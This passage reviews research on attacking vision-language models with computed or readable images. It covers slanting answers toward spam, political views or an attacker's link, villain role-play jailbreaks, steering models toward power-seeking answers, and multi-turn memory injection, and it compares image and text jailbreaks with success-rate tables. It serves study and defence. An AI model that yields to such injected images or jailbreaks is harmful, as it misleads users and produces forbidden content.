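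When the image did work, the model did more than repeat the prompt. LLaVA answered "the Tiber" when asked which river runs beside the Eiffel Tower. The prompt had mentioned Rome and the Colosseum but no river, so the model must have combined the false location with facts it had already learned about Rome.

The jailbreak column dips at the top, which is odd because the attacker has the most freedom there. Bailey and colleagues suspect that these images overfitted. They had computed the images to make the model begin a compliant answer, and some images made it write the opening without giving the answer itself.

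None of this carried over to another model in their tests. They computed one image using LLaVA and InstructBLIP together, and it produced the fixed sentence in 99.8% of cases on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP. It never produced the sentence on BLIP-2, which they had not used to compute the image.

### Slants that still answer the question

A fixed sentence wouldn't count as a meta-instruction. Zhang and colleagues require every answer to meet two conditions:

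$$
\alpha\big(\theta(p, x_\delta),\, z\big) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \beta\big(p,\, x,\, \theta(p, x_\delta)\big) = 1
$$

*θ*(*p*, *x*_δ) is the model's answer to question *p* about the altered image *x*_δ. The function α equals 1 if the answer has the property *z* that the attacker chose, such as a positive tone. The function β equals 1 if it is a suitable answer to the question about the original image *x*. Suppose the attacker wants a positive tone and a user asks what a chart of a falling share price shows. An answer that presents the fall as a chance to buy cheaply meets both conditions. A cheerful remark about the weather would meet only α, while a sober description of the fall would meet only β.

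To compute such an image, the attacker needs examples of relevant answers with the chosen slant. Zhang and colleagues took 15 photographs and had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each one, then answer them with that slant. They used 40% of the question-answer pairs to compute the image and the other 60% to test it. In Bailey and colleagues' terms, ChatGPT supplies the rule *B*. Prompt Matching can at best reproduce what the target model does when it reads a typed prompt, but ChatGPT's answers may have a slant that the target model wouldn't adopt on request.

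They tested twelve properties on three models. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that had the property with an unaltered image, with an unaltered image and a typed instruction, and with the altered image alone, in that order. The limit on pixel changes was 32/255.

| Property of the answer | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
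| Negative | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
| Neutral | 66 / 78 / 70 | 84 / 82 / 85 | 63 / 69 / 83 |
| Formal | 99 / 100 / 97 | 98 / 98 / 99 | 94 / 13 / 98 |
| Informal | 1 / 60 / 18 | 2 / 2 / 36 | 7 / 99 / 21 |
| English | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
| French | 0 / 77 / 79 | 0 / 8 / 31 | 0 / 5 / 36 |
| Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
| Republican slant | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
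| Democratic slant | 0 / 15 / 38 | 0 / 37 / 15 | 0 / 10 / 37 |
| Spam | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |
| Attacker's link | 0 / 11 / 22 | 0 / 9 / 25 | 0 / 1 / 31 |

The attacks succeeded most clearly with properties that never appeared without them. On MiniGPT-4, the share of answers with a Republican slant rose from 0 to 45%, and the share with spam rose from 0 to 51%. The results for English and formality are barely informative, because all three models already answered in English, and nearly always formally, without an attack.

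The images meant to make answers more negative raised negative sentiment only from 3% to 5% on LLaVA, and on InstructBLIP it fell from 26% to 18%. The sentiment classifier was trained on tweets, so it may be imprecise on answers about photographs, but it did register large rises in positive sentiment on both models. These two images would be of little use to an attacker who wants to make a product look bad.

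Averaged across the properties, ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers relevant to both the image and the question, compared with 0% of answers to jailbreak images, which were made with the earlier toxic method. Zhang and colleagues report relevance and the intended property separately, so the table doesn't show how many answers had both, but a lower bound can be calculated. On MiniGPT-4, 93% of answers to the politically slanted images were relevant to the original picture. If that figure also holds for the Republican slant alone, at least 45 + 93 − 100 = 38% of answers had the slant and were relevant.

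The relevance test used ChatGPT to check whether each answer addressed the question and the object in the picture. It did not check whether the answer was fair or true, so a misleading account of a chart could pass.

The test questions were also similar to the ones used to compute the images, because ChatGPT wrote both sets about the same 15 photographs. People's questions would vary more. The results also depend on a fairly visible change to the picture. When the limit on that change was halved to 16/255, positive answers on MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 26%, not far above the 18% for an unaltered image. All the rates in the table are for white-box attacks, and images computed on MiniGPT-4 had their weakest effect on GPT-4o.

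### Why a picture sometimes works where words fail

LLaVA answered in Spanish 1% of the time when given a typed instruction to do so, and 21% of the time when given an image altered for that purpose. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 1% and 37%. It seems strange that an altered image can make a model do something it rarely does when asked directly.

LLaVA's developers started with a language model from the Llama family, which could follow many kinds of instruction, and then trained it further on questions about images. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this extra training may have suppressed some of the model's earlier abilities without removing them. The model responds to a typed request in the way the extra training taught it to. An altered image acts as a soft prompt, so it can supply vectors that no typed sentence produces. Some of those vectors may restore the suppressed abilities.

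The results fit this account but don't test it directly. MiniGPT-4 followed the typed request for Spanish 79% of the time, and the image brought almost no improvement there, as we would expect if images only help where training has suppressed something. But the comparison was also uneven, because the attackers fitted each image to dozens of example answers about one photograph, while the typed instruction had a single fixed wording. Better wording might have closed some of the gap.

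InstructBLIP seems to have followed typed instructions particularly badly, which made it easy for an image to do better. A typed instruction to answer formally cut its share of formal answers from 94% to 13%. Where a model did follow typed instructions, the image often did worse. LLaVA gave positive answers 68% of the time with a typed instruction and 41% with the image, and for a Democratic slant the figures were 37% and 15%.

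In another example of the effect, MiniGPT-4 adopted a character voice from a picture after refusing a typed request. This example is a single dialogue, whereas the figures for Spanish cover many questions.

### Personas that unlock forbidden text

A chatbot that describes a photograph in the voice of a pirate writes nothing that safety tuning forbids, but attackers also use personas for jailbreaks. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied this with readable images in *Visual-RolePlay*. The picture introduces a villainous character, the accompanying text asks the model to play that character, and the harmful question is included.

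An attack counted as successful only if one language model judged the reply harmful and another judged it relevant to the question. Tests on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, compared the plain question, the role-play written entirely in text, and the role-play with the picture.

| Model | Plain question | Role-play in text | Role-play in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 11.7% | 39.4% | 41.6% |
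| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.1% | 30.3% |
| OmniLMM | 30.6% | 27.4% | 31.6% |
| InternVL-Chat-1.5 | 11.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 6.6% | 27.1% | 37.9% |

On most of these models, the role accounts for much of the rise in how often they answer, whether it is given in words or in a picture. The role made almost no difference on OmniLMM, because that model already answered the plain question nearly a third of the time. The picture raised the answer rate a lot on Qwen-VL-Chat and lowered it slightly on InternVL.

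The kind of character matters too. On a different set of harmful questions, Ma and colleagues replaced the picture of the villain with one of a harmless person and left the rest of the attack unchanged. The success rate fell on all four models they tested, including a drop from about 28% to 10% on InternVL. These models answered more readily when the picture showed someone who might plausibly have given the forbidden answer, so role-play in general doesn't seem to have been enough.

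A pirate voice and a villain's advice therefore call for different measures. Researchers need to show that the image caused the pirate voice, while for the villain's advice they need to show that the text is harmful and that the model wouldn't have written it without the image. One of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' LLaVA dialogues needs the second test because its hidden instruction concerns arson, although it uses the same dialog poisoning as the pirate picture.

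### Opinions and personality on newer models

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, tested slants that are neither silly nor plainly forbidden, such as contempt for a city or a taste for power. Besides the 2023-era LLaVA-1.5, they attacked Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL. They argue that hidden instructions can only work as well as the model follows instructions, so they gave the attack pairs of opposing answers to learn from. For an image *x* and a question *q*, *r*ₜ is an answer with the attacker's preference and *r*ₒ is an answer with the opposite one, usually the model's own. The attacker looks for a change *h* to the image that makes this loss small:

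$$
\mathcal{L}(h) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{f(r_t \mid x+h,\, q)}{f(r_t \mid x,\, q)} - \beta \log\frac{f(r_o \mid x+h,\, q)}{f(r_o \mid x,\, q)}\right)
$$

The function *f* gives the probability that the model writes an answer, and σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The constant β, which is unrelated to the β in Zhang and colleagues' condition, sets how strongly changes in these probabilities affect the loss. With β = 1, if the altered image changes neither probability, both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If the image doubles the probability of the wanted answer and halves that of its opposite, the expression inside σ becomes log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22. Developers use almost the same formula, called direct preference optimisation, to train a model towards answers that people prefer, but they adjust the model's weights,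 not the picture.

Lan and colleagues then had each model choose between two answers, one with the wanted preference and one against it. The table shows how often the model chose the wanted answer, first with the original image and then with the image altered within a limit of 16/255.

| Wanted preference | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama-3.2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about a city | 18.5% → 74.1% | 1.9% → 100% | 3.7% → 66.7% |
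| Negative about a pizza | 11.8% → 50.0% | 5.9% → 88.2% | 11.8% → 79.4% |
| Negative about a person | 0% → 60.0% | 10.0% → 50.0% | 10.0% → 100% |
| War over peace | 27.3% → 67.3% | 14.6% → 78.2% | 5.5% → 40.0% |

Negative opinions rose sharply in all three models here, but hardly moved in two of the three that Zhang and colleagues tested. The objective may be part of the reason, because it makes the model's usual praise less likely as well as making criticism more likely. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Zhang and colleagues classified the tone of free answers, while this table reports choices between two prepared answers.

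Choosing an answer is also easier than writing one, so Lan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the models' free answers from 1 to 5 for how fully they expressed the preference. On LLaVA-1.5, the score for answers about the city rose from 1.06 to 4.00. The two measures can rank methods differently. Llama-3.2 chose the negative answer about the person 83% of the time with a system prompt (instructions a developer places before the conversation) and 50% of the time with the altered image. But its free answers scored higher with the image (3.13) than with the system prompt (1.86).

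To test personality, the researchers used questions about whether a model would welcome more power or wealth, taken from an evaluation set by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The picture was unrelated to the questions. LLaVA-1.5 chose the power-seeking answer 56% of the time without the attack and 97.5% with it, and Llama-3.2's rate rose from 43.5% to 89%. Both starting rates were close to chance, so the attack did not have to overcome a firm preference. The study measured the models' answers and did not test how they would behave if they had power.

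The tests were small, with 30 questions for the person and 34 for the pizza, and each of these altered images was made from a single picture. Lan and colleagues also computed a decorative-looking frame that an attacker can put around other pictures. On landscapes not used to compute it, the frame raised the share of negative answers chosen from 28% to 53% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 23% to 100% on Llama-3.2. The frame makes the attack easier to repeat, but it adds a visible border.

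They tested only single questions. A slant that appears in the very first answer also gives the user an early chance to notice it. The attack in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* avoids this by keeping the conversation normal until the user raises a chosen topic. Its objective has two parts:

$$
\max_{\hat{x}} \; \log p(y_{normal} \mid t_{normal}, \hat{x}) + \log p(y_{target} \mid c^{(k)} \,\|\, t_{trigger}, \hat{x})
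$$

The first part rewards a normal answer *y*_normal to an ordinary opening question *t*_normal, such as a request for a caption. The second rewards the attacker's message *y*_target when the user asks the trigger question after an earlier conversation *c*⁽ᵏ⁾. The researchers vary the length of that conversation while computing the image, so that the image doesn't depend on the trigger question coming at a particular point.

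The image stays in the model's input throughout the conversation, so this attack doesn't need a visible instruction in the history to carry its effect forward, as dialog poisoning does. The researchers tried to steer advice on shares, elections, cars and phones from Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. They changed each pixel value by no more than 8/255 of its range. They computed the images with conversations of up to 8 turns and tested them with up to 27, on topics such as travel plans and Wi-Fi trouble. An attack counted as successful only if the message appeared at the right moment and none of its keywords appeared earlier.

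The attack worked with at least some images for every model and topic tested, including one where the chatbot was made to recommend a car that doesn't exist. Success varied widely by model and conversation, and the newer Qwen3-VL generally resisted better than Qwen2.5-VL. An older type of attack, computed for a single question, failed almost completely after the first turn.

Some conversations passed the keyword check but weren't entirely normal. Four people read a sample of the ordinary answers from successful attacks and rated 95% of them helpful. But in one published conversation, the user shows Qwen2.5-VL a photograph of a landmark in Seville and then asks how to organise an email inbox, and the model begins by explaining that the picture can't be used for that. In another, the user starts with the same photograph and asks about affordable holidays in Europe, and the model recommends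 Seville and the landmark. Both answers pass the check because neither mentions the share the attacker wants to promote.

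## Are attacks through images stronger than attacks through text?

In several of the experiments above, a typed instruction worked at least as well as an altered image. Images do have one clear advantage, which is that an attacker with a model's weights can compute a harmful image much more easily than a harmful string of words. But when researchers have put the same harmful requests to recent chatbots as text and as images, text has usually been at least as effective.

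### Why pixels are easier to search than words

Computed text and image attacks are both meant to make a chosen kind of reply more probable, but the attacker has to search for them differently. In an image, the attacker can raise a pixel value by 1/255, check the result and take another small step. Text doesn't allow such small steps because it is made of discrete tokens. The gradient shows which direction to move a token's embedding, but the attacker can only swap the token for another one, whose embedding may be far away.

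A toy example shows why gradients can be a better guide for adjusting pixels than for swapping words. Suppose the loss depends on a single number *z* and equals (*z* − 1)². The input starts at *z* = 0, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2, so increasing *z* should lower the loss. With a pixel, an attacker can increase *z* in small steps until *z* = 1 and the loss is 0. With text, suppose the nearest other word is at *z* = 3. Based on the gradient, switching to that word should lower the loss by 6, but it raises the loss from 1 to 4 because the jump goes far past the best point.

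Text attacks therefore use the gradient only to shortlist promising swaps. They then run the model on many of these to see which lower the loss, and this testing takes most of the computation.

Qi and colleagues also compare the number of possible inputs. MiniGPT-4 gives an image 32 token positions. The first line below counts the possible images, and the second counts the texts that fit in the same 32 positions with a dictionary of 10,000 words:

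$$
256^{3 \times 224 \times 224} = 256^{150{,}528} \approx 10^{362{,}507}
$$

$$
(10^{4})^{32} = 10^{128}
$$

There are far more possible images than texts, but this doesn't prove that images are the stronger channel. Nobody could try even 10¹²⁸ texts, so a channel's strength depends on how many inputs work and how easily a search finds one. Most of the images are also near-duplicates, because changing one pixel by 1/255 creates a new image but leaves the 32 vectors almost the same.

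In the attack on MiniGPT-4, each colour value could change by at most 16 steps out of 255. That leaves at most 33 options per value and about 10²²⁸⁵⁷⁹ possible images. The image that Qi and colleagues found among these made the model about as toxic as the text they found among 10¹²⁸ possible texts.

### The matched test on MiniGPT-4

To compare the two attacks, the researchers replaced the 32 image vectors with the embeddings of 32 text tokens and searched for tokens that made the same 66 abusive sentences likely. They put no limits on what the text could look like. The search took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack, but its final loss was still higher than that of the most tightly limited image.

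| Share of outputs | No attack | Image, ε = 16/255 | Best image | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any toxic attribute (Perspective) | 34.8% | 53.6% | 67.2% | 54.8% |
| Any toxic attribute (Detoxify) | 29.1% | 46.4% | 61.4% | 49.2% |
| Identity attack (by hand) | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation (by hand) | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence or crime (by hand) | 50.1% | 80.0% | 87.3% | 24.0% |
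| Malice towards humanity (by hand) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 73.3% | 26.7% |

The best image scores higher than the text in every row, although this column takes the highest score from four images each time and there was only one text. The subtle image scores slightly lower than the text on both toxicity measures and on disinformation, but much higher on violence and malice.

On prompts about violence and crime, the model gave harmful answers less often under the text attack than with no attack. Qi and colleagues don't explain this. The attack's string of computed tokens may confuse the model about what the user wants, which would keep it from giving the harmful answer. The attack also wasn't the only difference between the two conditions, because the unattacked model's input included a picture of a panda and the text attack's input had no picture.

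Qi and colleagues caution that no theory guarantees an advantage for images, and that better methods of searching for text attacks might narrow the gap.

### When a failed attack proves nothing

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether the text attacks of the time were good enough to test safety tuning. They used ARCA, the strongest text attack they knew of, to try to make language models write a toxic word or short phrase in a chat. When ARCA could choose 30 tokens after the user's question, it succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no safety tuning, and 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had some.

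This could mean that Vicuna's tuning was robust, or only that ARCA was weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that were known to have a solution. For example, GPT-2 nearly always writes "Obama" after the word "Barack", but if the earlier text has opened a square bracket just before the name, it may write a closing bracket instead. They found such rare cases by trying huge numbers of inputs, then gave ARCA the same task. It solved 11% of the cases, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Because ARCA missed most of the solutions known to exist, its results on Vicuna can't show that the model is safe.

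By contrast, Carlini and colleagues used images to make three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, write the chosen toxic text in 100% of cases. The test was easy to pass, since a reply counted as a success if a listed word appeared anywhere in it. In one of the text experiments, a reply counted even though Vicuna swore at the user and then added that it was kidding.

The image results also suggested that chatbots that accept only text might be vulnerable. An image reaches the language model as vectors, so some vectors evidently make a safety-tuned model misbehave. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that some strings of words would do the same and that a better search would find them.

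### The text attack that changed the picture

A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published a better search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It computes a short suffix, mostly gibberish, that a user adds to a harmful request. They aimed for a reply that begins by agreeing to the request, rather than for particular harmful sentences, because a model that has agreed tends to go on to comply. At each step, their search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), considers swaps at every position in the suffix, whereas AutoPrompt, the older method that Qi and colleagues had used, picks one position in advance and tries swaps only there.

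That small change had a large effect on the hardest task, making a model write one exact harmful string:

| Task | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an exact harmful string | Vicuna-7B | 25% | 88% |
| Write an exact harmful string | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3% | 57% |
| Comply with new harmful requests | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
| Comply with new harmful requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 84% |

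For the last two rows, Zou and colleagues computed one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others, so text attacks can be universal too. The third row fits least well with the idea that images are inherently stronger. AutoPrompt jailbroke Vicuna almost every time when it was optimized to make the model agree to the request. MiniGPT-4 runs on a larger Vicuna, so Qi and colleagues' text attack may have done poorly partly because abusive sentences were a bad target for it, not only because words are hard to search.

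The suffixes also worked on closed chatbots. Zou and colleagues computed several on open models and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. Counted this way, the attack succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4, 66.0% to Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% to Claude 2. No single suffix succeeded on more than 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 or 34.5% to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's conversations.

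Text attacks now seem to transfer between models better than image attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested text jailbreaks on a family of 16 VLMs between which image jailbreaks had failed to transfer. The text jailbreaks did transfer, apparently best between VLMs that shared a type of language model. The proposed explanation is that words are the same data for every model, whereas an image acts through vectors whose meaning depends on how a particular VLM connects its image encoder to its language model.

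### Matched tests on newer models

Computed images now work better than computed text against some models and worse against others. *FORCE* (2025) used the same set of harmful requests to compare GCG suffixes, computed on the language model Mistral-7B, with images from the standard gradient method and from a new method designed to transfer better to other models.

| Model | GCG text | Standard image | New image method |
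|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 74% | 61% | 69% |
| InstructBLIP | 53% | 84% | 92% |
| Idefics3 | 34% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2 Vision | 13% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5% | 5% | 11% |

The text had an unfair advantage on LLaVA-1.6, whose language model is a version of Mistral-7B. Neither the text nor the images had much effect on the two newest models in the table.

*JailBound* (2025) tested attacks made with full access to the models' weights. It found that changing the text worked better than changing the image on MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2.5-VL, and that the two worked about equally well on Llama-3.2. Changing both together worked best on all three models, with average success rates above 90%.

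Closely related models can also differ in whether they are more vulnerable to images or text. In *Retention Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2024) found that attacks on LLaVA succeeded 58% of the time with images and 9% with text, while attacks on InstructBLIP succeeded 50% of the time with images and 85% with text. They used different prompts and judges for images and text, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the judges alone are unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

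Most tests of commercial chatbots use prompts and pictures that people can read. In the largest, *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 272 harmful requests to 16 models. They worded each request in six ways, such as a story or an academic analysis, and paired each version with five kinds of picture. They then gave the instruction once as typed text and once as words inside an image, for a total of 16,320 prompts per model.

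Typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time, and the same instructions in an image succeeded 40.6% of the time. Models sometimes misread the image, but excluding those cases only raised the success rate for images to 42.3%. The wording of the instructions mattered far more than whether they were typed or in an image, with a gap of over 40 percentage points between the most and least successful kinds of wording.

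Wang and colleagues also measured how much an accompanying picture raised the success rate. Compared with no picture, random noise raised it by 0.8 percentage points and a nature photograph by 0.7. A picture of a document that seemed to authorise the request raised it by 13 points, from 34.8% to 47.7%, so the gain came mostly from what the picture showed. They did not test computed adversarial images, and the result for random noise is not evidence of how well those work.

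The models' scores ranged from 78.4% for GLM-4.6V to 2.2% for GPT-5, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 9.0%. GPT-5 was also the judge, which may have helped its score.

In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 363 harmful scenarios written by experienced testers. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with a picture, and both used the same strategy. Eighteen people rated the models' replies in English or Mexican Spanish, and any reply rated even mildly harmful counted as a successful attack. Text-only attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time and attacks with a picture 24.4%, which is no clear difference. In English, adding a picture made little difference for three of the four models.

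| Model (English prompts) | Text only | With a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% |

Text attacks had a larger advantage over image attacks on the previous generation of models, which Van Doren and Ford (2025) tested with the same scenarios in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 30.1% of the text-only prompts and 8.4% of those with a picture. Qwen VL Plus was the exception, giving harmful answers to 31.9% of the text-only prompts and 45.4% of those with a picture.

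In some tests, attacks through images were clearly stronger than attacks through text, but this depended on the type of request and the type of attack. In *Beyond Text* (2025), models from the Llama-4 family refused nearly all the harmful requests when they were typed. When the requests appeared as words in an image, the models answered 75% of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 9.1% of a more general set. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports mixed results. Models gave fewer harmful answers when harmful riddles were shown as pictures than when they were written in words, partly because the models misunderstood the pictures more often. But two Qwen3-VL models were much easier to jailbreak when a harmless word replaced a harmful one inside a picture than when the same swap was made in typed text.

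### What an image adds

Besides their success rates, image and text attacks differ in the work they require and in who is likely to notice them, and both differences matter to an attacker choosing between them.

| | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Gradient steps change all the pixels at once. Anyone can put readable words in a picture. | Computed text needs a slower search, with about 12 times the computation on MiniGPT-4. A handwritten jailbreak needs only trial and error. |
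| Visibility to the user | Computed changes range from faint grain to obvious static. Readable words may be plain or nearly hidden. | A computed suffix looks like gibberish, and a handwritten jailbreak looks like a strange instruction. |
| Need for model access | Computed images usually need the weights of the target or a close relative. Readable ones need none. | Computing text takes some model's weights, but the result has transferred more easily. Handwritten text needs none. |
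| Reuse across questions | One image can affect many questions, and it stays in the conversation. | One suffix can work with many requests, but someone has to add it. |
| Ease of filtering | Software can extract readable words and check them. Computed changes contain no words to extract. | A filter can check the text directly, and gibberish stands out. |

Someone who can already type a jailbreak into a chatbot usually gains little from an image. They have no other user to hide the attack from, and rewording the request takes less effort than computing an image's pixels. If they have the model's weights, they can also retrain it until it stops refusing. An image helps them mainly when the model's safeguards are weaker for images than for text, as seems to have been the case with Llama-4, or when a picture makes the request look legitimate.

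Images have an advantage when an attacker can't type into the victim's chat and has to get the attack past an honest person. In the MiniGPT-4 test, the panda image with pixel changes of up to 16/255 and the computed text made the model about equally toxic, but more people would upload a slightly grainy panda than would paste 32 tokens of gibberish into a chat.

This attacker can also plant text, for instance in a web page that the victim asks a chatbot to summarise. If the model follows readable instructions, they give the attacker much finer control than an altered image does. For example, the false claim about the Eiffel Tower worked far better as typed text than as a subtly altered image. A computed image is therefore most useful when the attacker can only get a picture into the conversation, or when the victim would notice written instructions.

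## Why does safety tuning miss attacks that come through images?

Most of the models in the experiments above had some safety tuning, but images still made many of them produce harmful text. This is partly because tuning teaches a model to handle ordinary inputs, while an attacker searches for unusual ones. A model tuned to refuse a request in text may also fail to refuse the same request when a picture conveys it. And training a language model to use images may weaken its refusals even when nobody is attacking it.

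All three explanations could be true at once, but they suggest different remedies. If a model hasn't learned to recognise a harmful request in a picture, tuning it on pictures should help, though much less against an attacker who can search the model for whatever the tuning missed.

### An average against a worst case

Safety tuning changes the model's weights, θ, to make a loss small on average over a set of examples. The attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for the one image that makes the loss as large as possible:

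$$
\text{Developer: } \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,q)\sim D}\big[\ell(\theta;\, x, q)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{Attacker: } \max_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{B}}\; \ell(\theta;\, \hat{x}, q)
$$

Here *x* is an image, *q* is a harmful request, and *D* is the set of tuning examples. The loss ℓ is high when the model complies and low when it refuses. 𝓑 is again the set of images the attacker allows.

A low average failure rate is very weak evidence about the worst case. Suppose that after safety tuning, only one in a billion altered versions of a panda picture made the model comply. Someone who tested random alterations would probably never find one. But a budget of 16/255 allows up to about 10²²⁸⁵⁷⁹ versions of the picture, so up to about 10²²⁸⁵⁷⁰ would still work, and an attacker can use the model's gradient to search for them.

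In 2023 Qi and colleagues tried their attack on a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, which they considered the most thoroughly tuned open language model of the time. The language model's developers had used instruction tuning and repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with data from testers who tried to provoke bad behaviour. The table shows the share of outputs on RealToxicityPrompts that Perspective rated toxic.

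| Model | Language model | No attack | Image computed on this model | Best image computed on another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna | 34.8% | 67.2% | 52.4% |
| InstructBLIP | Vicuna | 34.2% | 61.3% | 57.5% |
| LLaVA | LLaMA-2-Chat | 9.2% | 52.3% | 20.6% |

Without an attack, the LLaMA-2 model was toxic about a quarter as often as the other two. Under attack it was still the least toxic, but its rate rose by 43 percentage points, more than either of the others did. Stronger safety tuning seems to have lowered the model's normal toxicity rate without stopping the attack. Images computed on the other models affected it much less, which fits the idea that the attack works mainly by finding weaknesses specific to the target model.

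The three models also differ in how they connect images to text and in their other training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety tuning. Researchers ran a better test the following year, attacking the same model before and after extra safety tuning.

### When a picture carries the request

*FigStep* (2023) introduced a very simple attack that puts the harmful request in an image as written words. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) split the request between a vague, harmless typed prompt and a computed image that supplied the forbidden subject. The paper argued that safety tuning on text had taught the models to refuse a dangerous sentence, but not to refuse the same meaning when part of it came from an image.

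Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. They gave one copy of LLaVA-1.5 extra safety tuning on text alone and tuned another on VLGuard, their collection of images with harmful and harmless requests. The table shows how often each copy answered instead of refusing.

| Test | No extra tuning | Tuned on text | Tuned with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed harmful request, no image | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
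| Same request plus a phrase that pushes for compliance | 78.3% | 8.9% | 13.1% |
| Typed harmful request about a harmless image | 87.5% | 85.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmful image | 72.6% | 56.6% | 0.2% |
| FigStep | 90.4% | 87.0% | 0% |

Tuning on text worked well on text and did almost nothing against FigStep. The last copy trained on data that resembles the VLGuard tests, which inflates its scores on them, but that data did not include FigStep.

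In the third row, the harmful requests were typed in plain words and paired with harmless pictures, yet the copy tuned on text still answered 85% of them. Hiding the meaning in the picture therefore can't fully explain why the text tuning failed. Simply having an image in the input may have been enough to keep the tuning from working.

LLaVA-1.5 is an old model with little safety tuning of its own. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* tests six much newer models and conveys harmful requests in four ways. One is a visual cipher, a row of symbols with a key. Two others replace an object or a word with something harmless, so the model has to infer the original from the rest of the picture. The fourth uses picture riddles. Each of the four methods also has a text version. Three language models judged the replies, and only a usable answer to the harmful request counted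 as a success.

Each cell below shows the success rate in text, then in pictures. For the ciphers and replacements, the researchers tried each request five times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. For the riddles, they tried several combinations.

| Model | Cipher | Replaced object | Replaced word | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 / 40.9 | 8.1 / 4.1 | 8.1 / 12.9 | 39.6 / 13.8 |
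| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 8.2 | 16.9 / 11.5 | 16.9 / 14.4 | 24.5 / 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 / 97.5 | 58.8 / 52.0 | 58.8 / 32.8 | 67.9 / 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 / 14.5 | 19.0 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 48.6 | – / 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 / 86.2 | 29.5 / 35.6 | 29.5 / 51.5 | 51.6 / 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 / 87.4 | 39.0 / 41.1 | 39.0 / 58.1 | 62.3 / 38.4 |

In the result the researchers report in their summary, the cipher attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 40.9% of the time in pictures and 10.7% in text. On a single attempt, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%, which is a similar ratio but a much lower risk per attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5 is clearly better at refusing a coded request when the code is written as text than when it is shown in a picture.

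The pattern is much weaker across the whole table, where pictures did better than text in 11 of the 23 comparisons. On three of the models the text cipher worked about 85% of the time or more, so their tuning had missed coded requests in general, not only coded pictures. A low figure for pictures isn't always a sign of good tuning, because a model that misunderstands a picture, as often happened with the riddles, has no chance to refuse the request. The researchers warn that these attacks may become more effective as models get better at understanding images.

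They also reran FigStep, an older attack. Within five attempts, it succeeded on 49.1% of requests to Qwen3-VL-235B and 45.9% to Claude Haiku 4.5, but on no more than 11.3% to any of the other four models. Some developers have evidently defended against it better than others.

To see what might be going wrong, the researchers looked inside Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that wasn't one of the six. They used the logit lens, a method that shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. When the model was given a picture in which a harmless object had replaced a dangerous one, words for the dangerous object ranked high in the middle layers. The word for the harmless object became likely again only in the last layer. So the model had apparently inferred what the scene implied, even though its answer named what was visible.

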